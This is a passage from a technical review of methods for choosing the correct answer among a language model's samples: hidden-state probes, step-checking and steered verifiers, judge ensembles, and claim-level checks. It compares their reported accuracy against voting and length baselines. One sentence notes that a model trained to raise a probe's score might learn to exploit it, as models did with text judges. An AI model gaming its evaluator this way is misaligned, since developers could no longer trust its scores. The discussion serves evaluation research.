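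All three candidates start from the same state because they answer the same prompt. Subtracting that state moves them all by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. But it makes traces from different questions easier to compare with one pair of averages.

In a real model, each difference contains far more numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 hidden-state numbers each, or 131,072 in total. CLUE still needs no training beyond computing the two averages.

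### Four more problems out of thirty

Liang and colleagues tested CLUE on three reasoning models, using averages computed from older AIME problems and the harder part of MATH. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives coverage with 64 samples.

| Model and test | Random answer | Vote of all 64 | CLUE's top answer | Vote of CLUE's top 16 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
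| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
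| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

The headline result, in the first row, is a rise from 56.7% to 70.0%, or from 17 to 21 of 30 problems. Even if CLUE gained four problems and lost none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. The other AIME gains were at most two problems.

CLUE's consistency is more persuasive than its headline result. A vote among its top 16 answers beat the full vote in seven rows and tied it in two. The choice of 16 matters, though, because with Polaris-4B on AIME 2025, a vote among the top 4 scored 76.7%, below the full vote.

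CLUE's single top answer was less reliable. On GPQA it did worse than the full vote for two of the three models, and for Polaris-4B it did worse than an answer picked at random. The averages came from mathematics problems, so GPQA also tests whether they carry over to science. Judging by the vote among the top 16, they seem to do so only slightly.

CLUE was 80.9% accurate at judging whether single solutions from Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024 were correct, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o. For solutions from Polaris-4B, the gap was small, with CLUE at 81.1% and GPT-4o at 80.1%. About 79% of Polaris-4B's solutions were correct, so a verifier that accepted every solution would have done nearly as well as either.

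GPT-4o is also an undemanding comparison beside newer judges. Liang and colleagues did not compare CLUE with a trained reward model.

CLUE did less well on WebInstruct-verified, a dataset of questions on subjects including physics, law and finance, even with averages recomputed from that dataset. Its accuracy was 60.4% on Nemotron-1.5B's solutions and 59.2% on Polaris-4B's, compared with 54.0% and 48.1% for GPT-4o. Nemotron-1.5B's solutions appear to include 1,263 correct and 2,737 wrong ones. If so, marking them all wrong would have been 68.4% accurate, 8 percentage points better than CLUE.

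The abstract of the version published at ACL in July 2026 keeps the headline figures but narrows the claim. The 2025 abstract described correctness as "a geometrically separable signature", while the new one reports "measurable geometric differences" and limits the method to tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure.

### Difficulty and length

CLUE's two averages may differ in problem difficulty as well as correctness. Liang and colleagues drew the correct and wrong traces at random from a large pool without matching them by problem. In such a pool, most correct traces come from easy problems and most wrong traces from hard ones. The average for wrong traces therefore partly reflects how the model reasons about hard problems, and recognising a hard problem doesn't help in choosing among answers to it.

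Length is a more serious alternative explanation because it also varies among answers to the same problem. Long traces often accompany wrong answers, and the hidden state at the end of a trace could reflect how much text came before it. Althoubi found that length alone ranked a correct MATH-500 answer above a wrong one between 84% and 93% of the time for all eight models. The figure reached 96.5% for one model on AMC problems, and figures on multiple-choice questions were between 52% and 80%.

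CLUE similarly gains the most on open-ended mathematics and less on multiple-choice science. This doesn't prove that CLUE measures length. The mathematics averages may just fit science questions badly, and Althoubi's figures compare answers to different problems, so differences in length partly reflect difficulty.

Althoubi also tested the number of hedging words in Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500 problems. This count ranked correct answers above wrong ones 81% of the time, but that fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Models hedge more in longer answers, so the count mostly measured length. Althoubi therefore recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside any new signal.

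Liang and colleagues report no such baseline. They could compute one without new samples by voting among the 16 shortest of the 64 traces. If that vote also solved 21 of the 30 problems, hidden states would not be needed to explain the result. The baseline would also matter for the argument about style, because they criticise text-based verifiers for overrating long wrong answers, and a verifier that favoured short traces would have a length bias too.

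### Trained probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a larger model's internal numbers. It can learn which of those numbers matter, whereas CLUE gives every number in the hidden state a fixed role.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiLaVe, a probe built from decision trees. It scores the hidden state of each of a solution's last 16 tokens at five layers, then averages the 80 scores. On MATH-500 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 67% for token probabilities and 79% for the model's own rating of its confidence. Two reward models that read the text, each trained on about 50 times as many examples, scored 79% and 90%.

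Part of that 88% must come from recognising hard problems. Piotrowski and colleagues found that hidden states from the first few tokens of a MATH solution already predicted correctness better than chance, before the model had generated any of the working. Recognising a hard problem can help decide how many samples to draw, but not which one to submit.

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) addresses this by training a probe to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. The probe has about 2 million parameters and reads the final layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. On GSM8K solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, it ranked correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem 71% of the time.

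One-Token Verification, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, adds a special token to compute a score. Small add-on weights, active only for that token, let the model use the vectors it has stored for all earlier tokens. A final component turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The system can do this partway through a solution, and each score requires processing one extra token.

| Method | What it reads | Labelled training data | Added cost | Reported gain |
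|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | Change in every layer during reasoning | 20,000 traces | Two averages and a distance calculation | 0 to 13 points over a vote of 64, using the top 16 |
| LiLaVe | Last 16 tokens, five layers | About 5,000 solutions per benchmark | Decision trees that run on a laptop | Weighted vote beats plain vote, but only slightly on two of four test sets |
| HSRM | Final layer at the end of each step | 64 solutions per training problem | About 2 million parameters | Matches or beats a 55-million-parameter text verifier in 15 of 16 settings |
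| One-Token Verification | Stored vectors for every token | 8 solutions to each of about 17,000 problems | One extra token per score | 2 to 8 points over a vote of 128 |

*ReProbe* (2026) belongs to the same family. According to Li and Zhu, it applies small probes to every token and combines the results into a score for each reasoning step, which can guide a search for a solution.

Almost all of the gains over plain voting come from using the verifier's scores to weight or filter the votes. Piotrowski and colleagues found that submitting LiLaVe's top-scoring candidate did worse than plain voting once there were many samples. They suspect, as Cobbe and colleagues did, that some wrong answers fool the verifier. One-Token Verification's top-scoring trace also did worse than a plain vote with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. It was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the plain vote and 69.3%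 for the method's weighted vote. Li and Zhu do not include majority voting among their baselines, so their results don't show whether HSRM would beat it.

One-Token Verification seems to contradict Althoubi's finding that weighting doesn't help. On AIME 2024, its weighted vote raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 75.4% to 83.3% when some traces were discarded, and to 82.1% when none were. But Zhuang and colleagues used 128 votes to Althoubi's eight, and trained their probe on far more data. The gain is only about two and a half problems out of 30. They averaged 64 runs, which reduces the random variation from sampling but not from the choice of problems in the competition.

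Scoring traces during generation can also reduce computation. In one version, Zhuang and colleagues started 128 traces and dropped the lower-scoring half every 300 tokens until one remained, which avoided generating nearly 90% of the tokens. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 67.0%, compared with 60.3% for a single trace and 75.4% for a full vote.

The way they trained these scores builds in a preference for short correct solutions. At token t of a trace with T tokens, the target is

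0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T,

where y is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. At token 2,000, a correct trace of 4,000 tokens has a target of 0.75, while an equally correct trace of 8,000 tokens has 0.625. A system that drops low scorers early will tend to keep the shorter one. The preference disappears from the targets at the end of the trace, where every correct solution has a target of 1.

### Transfer to new problems

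A probe that works on one kind of mathematics may fail on another. Piotrowski and colleagues trained LiLaVe on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. The table shows how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on linear equations | Tested on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86% | 87% | 84% |
| Linear equations | 75% | 93% | 71% |
| MATH | 72% | 53% | 88% |

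The probe trained on school word problems transferred well, but the one trained on competition problems performed close to chance on simple equations. So training on harder problems does not guarantee a more general probe.

HSRM transferred more evenly. Li and Zhu trained it on GSM8K or MATH-500 and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. HSRM beat the 55-million-parameter text verifier for every size of Qwen3 model and came close to a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that reads text. Many batches still contained a correct solution that none of the verifiers chose. All of these tests used mathematics problems, so they provide little evidence of how the probes would do on law or medicine.

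For reasoning models, it also matters which hidden states the probe reads. When Li and Zhu turned on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, HSRM ranked correct answers above wrong ones for the same problem 67% of the time when it read the whole trace, and 88% when it read only the answer that followed the reasoning. They suggest that a model may make an error partway through its reasoning and later correct it, so a hidden state from the middle can be a misleading guide to the final answer. The accuracy of the submitted answers rose much less, from 86.3% to 87.0%.

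### Whether hidden states escape the text

In a standard language model, hidden states depend only on the fixed weights and the text so far, so they aren't a separate record of how the model reached its answer. If a developer feeds the same prompt and trace back into the same model, it will compute the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. The only random part of generation is the choice of tokens, and the trace records those choices.

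A hidden-state verifier has no evidence that a reader of the full trace lacks, though it has more than a judge given only the final answer. But it can also use the model's own processing of the text, which may make errors easier to detect than from the words alone.

Piotrowski and colleagues gave solutions written by Phi-3.5-mini to Llama 3.1 8B and scored them from Llama's hidden states. This worked about as well as using Phi's own hidden states: 91% with Llama's against 93% with Phi's on MATH-500, 83% with both on GSM8K, and 83% against 79% on a variant of GSM8K. Llama had no access to Phi's internal computations, so most of the useful signal must be recoverable from the text.

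Liang and colleagues ran a similar test with CLUE and drew a different conclusion. They argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, separates correct and wrong reasoning more clearly in the model's hidden states than training on worked examples does. Using Nemotron-1.5B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, to read DeepSeek-7B's traces raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem, which is too small to support a claim about training methods. The result shows that CLUE can work on text without using the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

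The main benefit of using hidden states may therefore be that it saves computation. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with a text verifier of similar size that they trained from scratch. Given a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem, the text verifier ranked the correct one higher only 52% of the time, against 71% for HSRM. But a small model trained from scratch has to learn to process language before it can check mathematics, whereas HSRM uses the hidden states of a large model that can already do so. The 7-billion-parameter text verifier, which also started with a large model's language ability, roughly matched HSRM on GSM8K and did better on harder problems, but it used about 100,000 times as much computation per candidate.

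Hidden states can also contain information about style. Liang and colleagues say that early layers preserve features of wording. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, cues shifted a judge's hidden states in consistent directions. If correct answers in a probe's training data tended to have tidy headings, the probe could learn to give higher scores to hidden states shifted in the direction that represents headings.

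Probes have one advantage over many reward models: their labels record whether the final answer was right instead of which answer people preferred, so a taste for polished writing does not directly affect the labels. A text verifier trained on the same labels would share this advantage.

In the most direct test, Zhuang and colleagues edited solutions in two ways. Some edits shortened the solution, lengthened it or removed line breaks while leaving the reasoning intact. Others broke the reasoning by changing numbers, altering the logic or spoiling the last step. Their verifier's confidence rose for the correct versions and fell for the wrong ones, which is encouraging. But their example is a school problem whose whole solution is 2/2 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3. A broken step there is much easier to notice than an early, plausible mistake in a long competition solution. A harder test would use pairs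 like those in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive layout.

All four methods keep the model that writes the solutions fixed, so the results apply to choosing from a batch. A model trained to raise a probe's score might learn to exploit the probe, as models did with text-based judges.

### What a developer needs

Anyone can read the hidden states of a model with open weights, but only the company that runs a closed model can read that model's hidden states. A developer could instead have an open model read the closed model's answers, as Llama read Phi's, but that means running every candidate through a second model. It also works only on the text the closed model releases, which may leave out the reasoning.

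Even with open weights, a verifier that reads hidden states saves less time overall than its scoring speed suggests. Once the hidden states were available, LiLaVe scored 1,319 solutions in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a text verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. But generating the solutions takes far longer than scoring them with either verifier, so Piotrowski and colleagues put the overall saving at no more than half. They also warn that extracting hidden states can slow generation considerably.

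All these methods need enough correct and incorrect examples, labeled by a reliable checker. LiLaVe worked on MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini but fell to 53% with Gemma 2 2B. That model solved only about 5% of MATH problems, which probably left too few correct solutions to learn from.

A verifier that reads hidden states usually needs new examples for each new model, since the hidden states may differ in size and meaning. Simpler signals also need adjusting. When Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula on Gemma-3 and applied it to Olmo-3, it ranked answers almost as well as a formula fitted on Olmo-3 itself. But its probabilities were off by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for the formula fitted on Olmo-3. A developer who had set a cut-off of 80% confidence on Gemma-3 would have to reset it for Olmo-3.

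## Ways to make text-based verifiers more reliable

A developer who can't read a model's hidden states, or doesn't want to fit a new probe for every model, can try to improve a text-based verifier by letting it reason for longer, having it give finer scores, combining it with other verifiers, or having it check something outside the answer. Each method has improved selection in tests on fixed sets of candidates, but the gains are usually much smaller than the gap between selection accuracy and coverage.

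### Reasoning before the verdict

An ordinary reward model gives a solution a numerical score in a single pass. In 2024, researchers began training language models, which they called generative verifiers, to write a critique before giving a verdict. Writing the critique gives the model a chance to redo a calculation, and people can read the critique. A general-purpose model can do the same if prompted.

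Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, took this a long way with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Their system handled each question in four steps:

1. The model wrote 200 candidates.
2. It checked each candidate up to 50 times. In each check it rewrote the candidate as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a yes-or-no verdict.
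3. Each candidate's score was the share of checks it passed.
4. If the top three scores were within 5 percentage points and the final answers differed, the model compared those candidates in pairs. It found the points where two solutions diverged and decided which one was right at each point. The system submitted the candidate that won the most comparisons.

The table shows how many problems each method solved.

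| Test | One candidate | Vote of 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

These are single runs, but all the methods chose from the same candidates. On MATH, checking candidates one at a time did slightly worse than voting. The top three candidates passed nearly 90% of their checks on average, so the scores barely distinguished them. Direct comparison helped because models often miss an error in a solution but can recognise it when given its location, which a disagreement between two solutions provides.

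The method can find a correct answer that a vote would never choose. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 candidates gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That candidate passed 98% of its checks, the next-highest candidate passed 76%, and no candidate with the answer 1 passed more than 36%.

Best-of-N can become less accurate as the number of candidates grows, but Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they sampled more, up to 200, even among questions with at least one correct candidate. So the highest scores from this verifier went mainly to correct solutions. The researchers suggest that a larger batch is more likely to include a correct solution with clear, careful reasoning, which passes nearly every check.

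The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks lowered this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker lowered it to about $12. But Flash did worse as a checker on all four tests, and on MATH it scored below the plain vote.

The main weakness was missed errors. Zhao and colleagues built a small benchmark out of hard cases left over from their experiments. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 69%. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at this.

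### Critiques that may follow the verdict

A verifier can write a thorough-looking critique without properly checking the solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) studies verifiers that check a solution step by step and name the first wrong one. The researchers read cases where Qwen3-8B failed at this. When it missed an error, its critique tended to repeat the wrong step instead of redoing the calculation. When it rejected a correct step, it often treated a quibble about wording as a mistake in reasoning. The researchers suspected that the model was already inclined to accept or reject the step before it wrote the critique, and that the critique merely justified that verdict.

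To test this, they altered the model's hidden state at the paragraph breaks in its critique:

1. They collected flawed solutions whose error the verifier sometimes caught and sometimes missed over 16 attempts.
2. They averaged the hidden states just before the paragraphs that caught the error, and separately those just before the paragraphs that missed it.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction for strictness.
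4. They added this direction at every paragraph break while the verifier checked new solutions.

At the best setting, this made the verifier accept a third fewer flawed solutions on one set of mathematics problems. A similar direction for leniency reduced wrongful rejections by 56.5%.

In one case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unaltered verifier accepted this step, but with the strictness direction added, it calculated the correct result, x + 59, and rejected the step. The hidden state before a paragraph can therefore influence whether the verifier does the calculation. This fits the suspicion that the verifier reaches its verdict early, but it also shows that a critique can contain a real check. Because the researchers read only failures, they can't say how often critiques merely justify a verdict already reached.

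Making a verifier stricter on every solution also makes it reject more correct ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed VerifySteer, which uses a small probe to estimate whether a solution is correct, then makes the verifier stricter or more lenient accordingly. The table compares VerifySteer with a majority vote over eight critiques on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent competition problems. FARE-20B is a model fine-tuned for verification.

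| Verifier and method | Flawed solutions whose error it located | Correct solutions accepted | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one critique | 18.0% | 78.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, majority of eight | 18.8% | 92.1% | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 1.1 |
| FARE-20B, one critique | 28.5% | 76.2% | 1 |
| FARE-20B, majority of eight | 28.3% | 87.3% | 8.1 |
| FARE-20B, VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 1.3 |

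With eight critiques, both verifiers accepted more correct solutions but were hardly any better at locating errors. VerifySteer located more errors with little extra computation, though it still failed on well over half of the flawed solutions. It also needs access to the verifier's hidden states, so it can't be used with closed models. The test measures how well a verifier locates errors, so we don't know how much VerifySteer would improve the choice among candidates.

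### Finer ratings

A judge that rates candidates in whole numbers often gives two of them the same rating. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found such ties in 27% of comparisons between two attempts by coding agents in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They calculate a finer score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating.

Suppose a judge gives candidate A a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and gives candidate B 80% and 20%. If the judge reports only the most likely rating, both get a 5. The expected score, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, is 4.6 for A and 4.8 for B.

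Kwok and colleagues also average over K repeated evaluations and C criteria, such as whether an attempt meets every requirement and whether its logs show errors. The full score is

R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g),

where p(v_g) is the probability of the rating token v_g in a given evaluation, and φ(v_g) is the number it stands for.

The tests used Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Each comparison paired a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task. Going from 1 rating token to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using three criteria together ranked 78.3% of pairs correctly, compared with at most 76.4% for any one of them.

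These figures count a tie as a failure, which overstates the finer score's advantage, because a real system could break ties at random and get about half of them right. The effect is clearest in the test of GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities are not public. GPT-5.5's whole-number ratings ranked 74.9% of pairs correctly and tied on 10.9%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's analysis and supplied the rating probabilities, the share ranked correctly rose to 80.1%, with no ties. But breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would have given about 80.3%.

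In other tests, the expected score did better than random tie-breaking. On pairs of robot videos, an ordinary judge was right 70.8% of the time. Even if all its failures were ties, breaking them at random would raise its accuracy to only 85.4%, whereas expected scores averaged over eight evaluations reached 87.4%.

Kwok and colleagues also examined one pair of attempts to speed up a database query. The failed attempt never checked its new query against the old one on the original database. An ordinary judge with a scale of 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt in 12 of 100 evaluations and tied in the other 88, so breaking ties randomly would give 56 correct choices on average. Using the expected score on the same scale gave 69 correct choices, and using a 20-level scale gave 77.

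However, the expected score also ranked the failed attempt higher 31 times on the 5-level scale and 23 times on the 20-level scale, which the ordinary judge never did. This matters if a developer would respond to a tie by running another test or asking a person, because in these cases the expected score gives no tie to warn them.

### A tournament with fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number with what they call a pivot tournament. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, they convert each comparison into a probability that candidate i is better than candidate j:

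P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R_i − R_j))).

The tournament then has three steps:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which balances out position bias.
2. Choose the k candidates with the highest average probability of winning as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. Submit the candidate with the highest average over all its comparisons.

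Choosing among 20 candidates with three pivots takes at most 74 comparisons. On Terminal-Bench V2, this method chose a successful attempt 66.2% of the time, close to the 67.4% for comparing every pair. A random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time.

In the main result on this benchmark, the system chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task and scored 86.5% (77 of the 89 tasks). An average attempt scored 83.1% (about 74 tasks), and a perfect selector would have scored 92.1% (82 tasks). A gain of three tasks is modest evidence by itself, but the method also raised accuracy on 500 real software issues from 76.1% to 78.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 84.4% on those issues.

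Kwok and colleagues also report coverage of 98.9% for Terminal-Bench V2, based on the combined attempts of every system on the public leaderboard. At least one of these attempts succeeded on 88 of the 89 tasks, but no single system solved that many. No verifier could have reached 98.9% by choosing among GPT-5.5's five attempts, because all five failed on seven tasks.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

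Combining verifiers can help even when each is unreliable. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen used more than 30 reward models and LLM judges to assess answers to GPQA Diamond questions. Individually, the verifiers were right between 43% and 62% of the time. Accuracy was 91% when 20 or more agreed, but 48% when they split evenly.

A plain average gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. Better weights can be chosen without knowing the correct answers, using only how often the verifiers agree with each other. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and wrong candidates alike. If they make their mistakes independently, the first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The first and third agree 58% of the time, and the second and third 56%.

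Someone who knew only these three agreement rates could work backwards. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. To find the first verifier's accuracy, we multiply the two numbers that involve it and divide by the third:

0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64.

The positive square root is 0.8, which gives an accuracy of (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. The negative root, −0.8, would give 10%. The method rules this out by assuming that most of the verifiers are better than chance.

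Weaver uses the same principle with more verifiers. It turns every score into an accept-or-reject verdict, drops verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing, and estimates the true and false positive rates of the rest from how often they agree with each other. It then calculates the probability that each candidate is correct. It still needs correct answers for 1% of the data to set the score cut-offs.

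Shared errors can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose the first verifier is right 90% of the time, while the second and third are each right 60% of the time but always give the same verdict, perhaps because one is a copy of the other. The first agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 100% of the time. The same arithmetic then puts the first verifier's accuracy at 58% and that of the other two at 100%.

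Real verifiers share errors. *FUSE* reports strong correlations between some reward models' scores, even among answers that were all correct or all wrong. A standard method for combining verifiers, which assumes they are independent, did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings.

FUSE therefore adjusts the cut-offs that turn scores into verdicts so that the verdicts look as independent as possible. It can do this without correct answers because, for independent verifiers, dividing the three-way covariance of verifiers i, j and k by the covariance of i and j gives a number that depends only on k. If that number changes with the choice of i and j, the verifiers share errors, so FUSE searches for the cut-offs that make it change least. It then estimates each candidate's probability of being correct from every group of three verifiers, averages the estimates, and uses the averages to fit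 weights for the original scores.

The table gives selection accuracy in per cent. In these tests Weaver had correct answers for 5% of the questions, and FUSE had none.

| Test and source of candidates | Random candidate | Plain average of verifiers | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Shortlisted olympiad problems, Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
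| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 |

On GPQA Diamond, both methods scored well above the plain average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% for Weaver, but the 64.1% in the table comes from a re-run of their published code for the comparison with FUSE. On the olympiad problems, nine verifiers of similar quality made nearly independent errors, so choosing weights could help little.

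Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions from many subjects, was a much harder test. The comparison used only questions with at least one correct candidate among 50, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. Seven verifiers, including GPT-5.2, raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points over a random choice. Weighting can make better use of the verifiers' judgments, but it can't make up for information that all of them lack.

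Running dozens of verifiers on every candidate also takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. It kept up to 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification. Since it learns from Weaver's scores, it will probably also learn any mistakes that the verifiers share.

### Asking the same verifier again

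*FUSE* argues that running one verifier repeatedly adds little. Averaging its verdicts removes the variation between runs but doesn't change its average score for correct candidates or for wrong ones. This would explain why Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that five samples from a strong verifier usually did no better than one.

Kwok and colleagues, however, gained almost 3 points by going from one evaluation to 16. The two findings are compatible because selection depends on how often the correct candidate scores higher, which average scores alone do not determine. Suppose a judge accepts a correct candidate 70% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. If it evaluates each candidate once and ties are broken at random, the system picks the correct candidate 60% of the time. With enough repeated evaluations, the observed acceptance rates approach 70% and 50%, and the system almost always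 picks the correct one. If the judge instead accepts the wrong candidate 80% of the time, enough repetition makes the system almost always pick the wrong one.

Repeating a judge's evaluations removes random variation but leaves consistent mistakes in place. *FUSE* concedes that average accuracy does not determine selection accuracy, and Kwok and colleagues found that the gains shrank with more evaluations because the judge kept making the same errors on hard examples. This also fits the mixed effects of extra judge calls on stored samples. A few repeats are worth trying if a judge's verdicts vary a lot from call to call, but if they hardly vary, the money is better spent on a different verifier.

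### Checking the points on which candidates differ

Evidence from outside the answer can correct mistakes that every text-based verifier shares. For the divisibility question, a short program can test each number from 1 to 100 and count the 51 that qualify. Most questions have no such program, but some of the claims on which the candidates disagree may still be checkable.

The ten candidates for that question gave four different answers. The answers 67 and 83 both include 6, which should not count because it is divisible by both 2 and 3. Checking that one number eliminates six of the seven wrong candidates. The remaining wrong answer, 34, includes only numbers divisible by 2 but not by 3, so it omits 3, which should count. These two checks leave only 51, without anyone having to judge a whole solution.

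*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how efficient checking individual claims can be in an ideal case. Suppose the candidates differ on M yes-or-no claims and there is one candidate for every combination of answers. M checks then identify the correct candidate among 2^M. With M = 3, the eight candidates run from "no, no, no" to "yes, yes, yes", and each check eliminates half of those that remain, leaving four, then two, then one. Checking whole candidates one at a time could take seven checks, since ruling out seven leaves only the eighth. With 20 claims, 20 checks would separate about a million candidates.

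The result assumes that every check is exact and that every candidate clearly affirms or denies every claim. If each of the three checks were independently right 90% of the time, they would identify the correct candidate 73% of the time. Real candidates also tend to repeat a few combinations of claims, so there may be far fewer than 2^M distinct combinations to separate.

The practical method starts with the vote counts and records whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or doesn't mention it. It then chooses the check with the largest expected increase in the best candidate's score relative to the resources the check uses. Checking a claim would be useless if all the leading candidates agree about it, because the result would move their scores together.

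Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question. One check, for example, was which part of the body an image showed. For most checks, a larger model examined the image again, so the evidence came from outside the answer but not from a trusted source. The method beat a plain vote by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, and on two of the four sets the gain was within the margin of error. They estimated the reliability of each kind of check from the same data they used to measure the gains, which may have inflated the results.

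The main problem was the checks. On a scale where 0.5 means no ability to separate correct from wrong candidates, the larger model's judgments of single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, while its judgments of whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. Splitting an answer into small claims helps only if the claims are easier to check than the whole answer, and here they were not. On the hardest set, more than half of the questions that the vote got wrong had no correct candidate to choose.

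### Working backwards from the answer

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trains a second model to predict the reasoning that the first model would write, given a question and a final answer. To score a candidate solution, this inverse model computes the average log probability per token of the candidate's reasoning, given its answer. The reasoning should be harder to predict if the answer is wrong.

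In early tests, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, because the reasoning is so much longer. Korman therefore added a term to the training objective. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the average log probabilities that the inverse model gives to reasoning that led to correct and to wrong answers. The extra penalty is

max(m − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0),

which is zero once correct reasoning scores higher by at least m. Training requires questions with known answers, but choosing among candidates does not.

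Korman tested the method on GSM8K and Countdown, using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 32 candidates per question. In Countdown, the task is to combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The table leaves out questions on which the candidates were all correct or all wrong.

| Questions | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct candidates in the minority | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
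| Countdown, correct candidates in the majority | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, correct candidates in the minority | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct candidates in the majority | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On Countdown, the inverse model chose correctly 96.9% of the time overall. Length does not explain this, since choosing the candidate with the shortest reasoning was right 86.9% of the time. A system that stopped at the first candidate above a set score reached 96.2% after drawing about four candidates. These results are impressive, but a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution, and a simple program could check it perfectly.

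GSM8K answers are single numbers, so that test is closer to the problem developers face. There the inverse model solved about 27 more questions than the vote when correct candidates were in the minority, and about 23 fewer when they were in the majority. Overall it was right 76.5% of the time and the vote 75.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the better method for each question would require knowing whether the most common answer is wrong, which is what the verifier was meant to find out.

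## Evidence from systems in use

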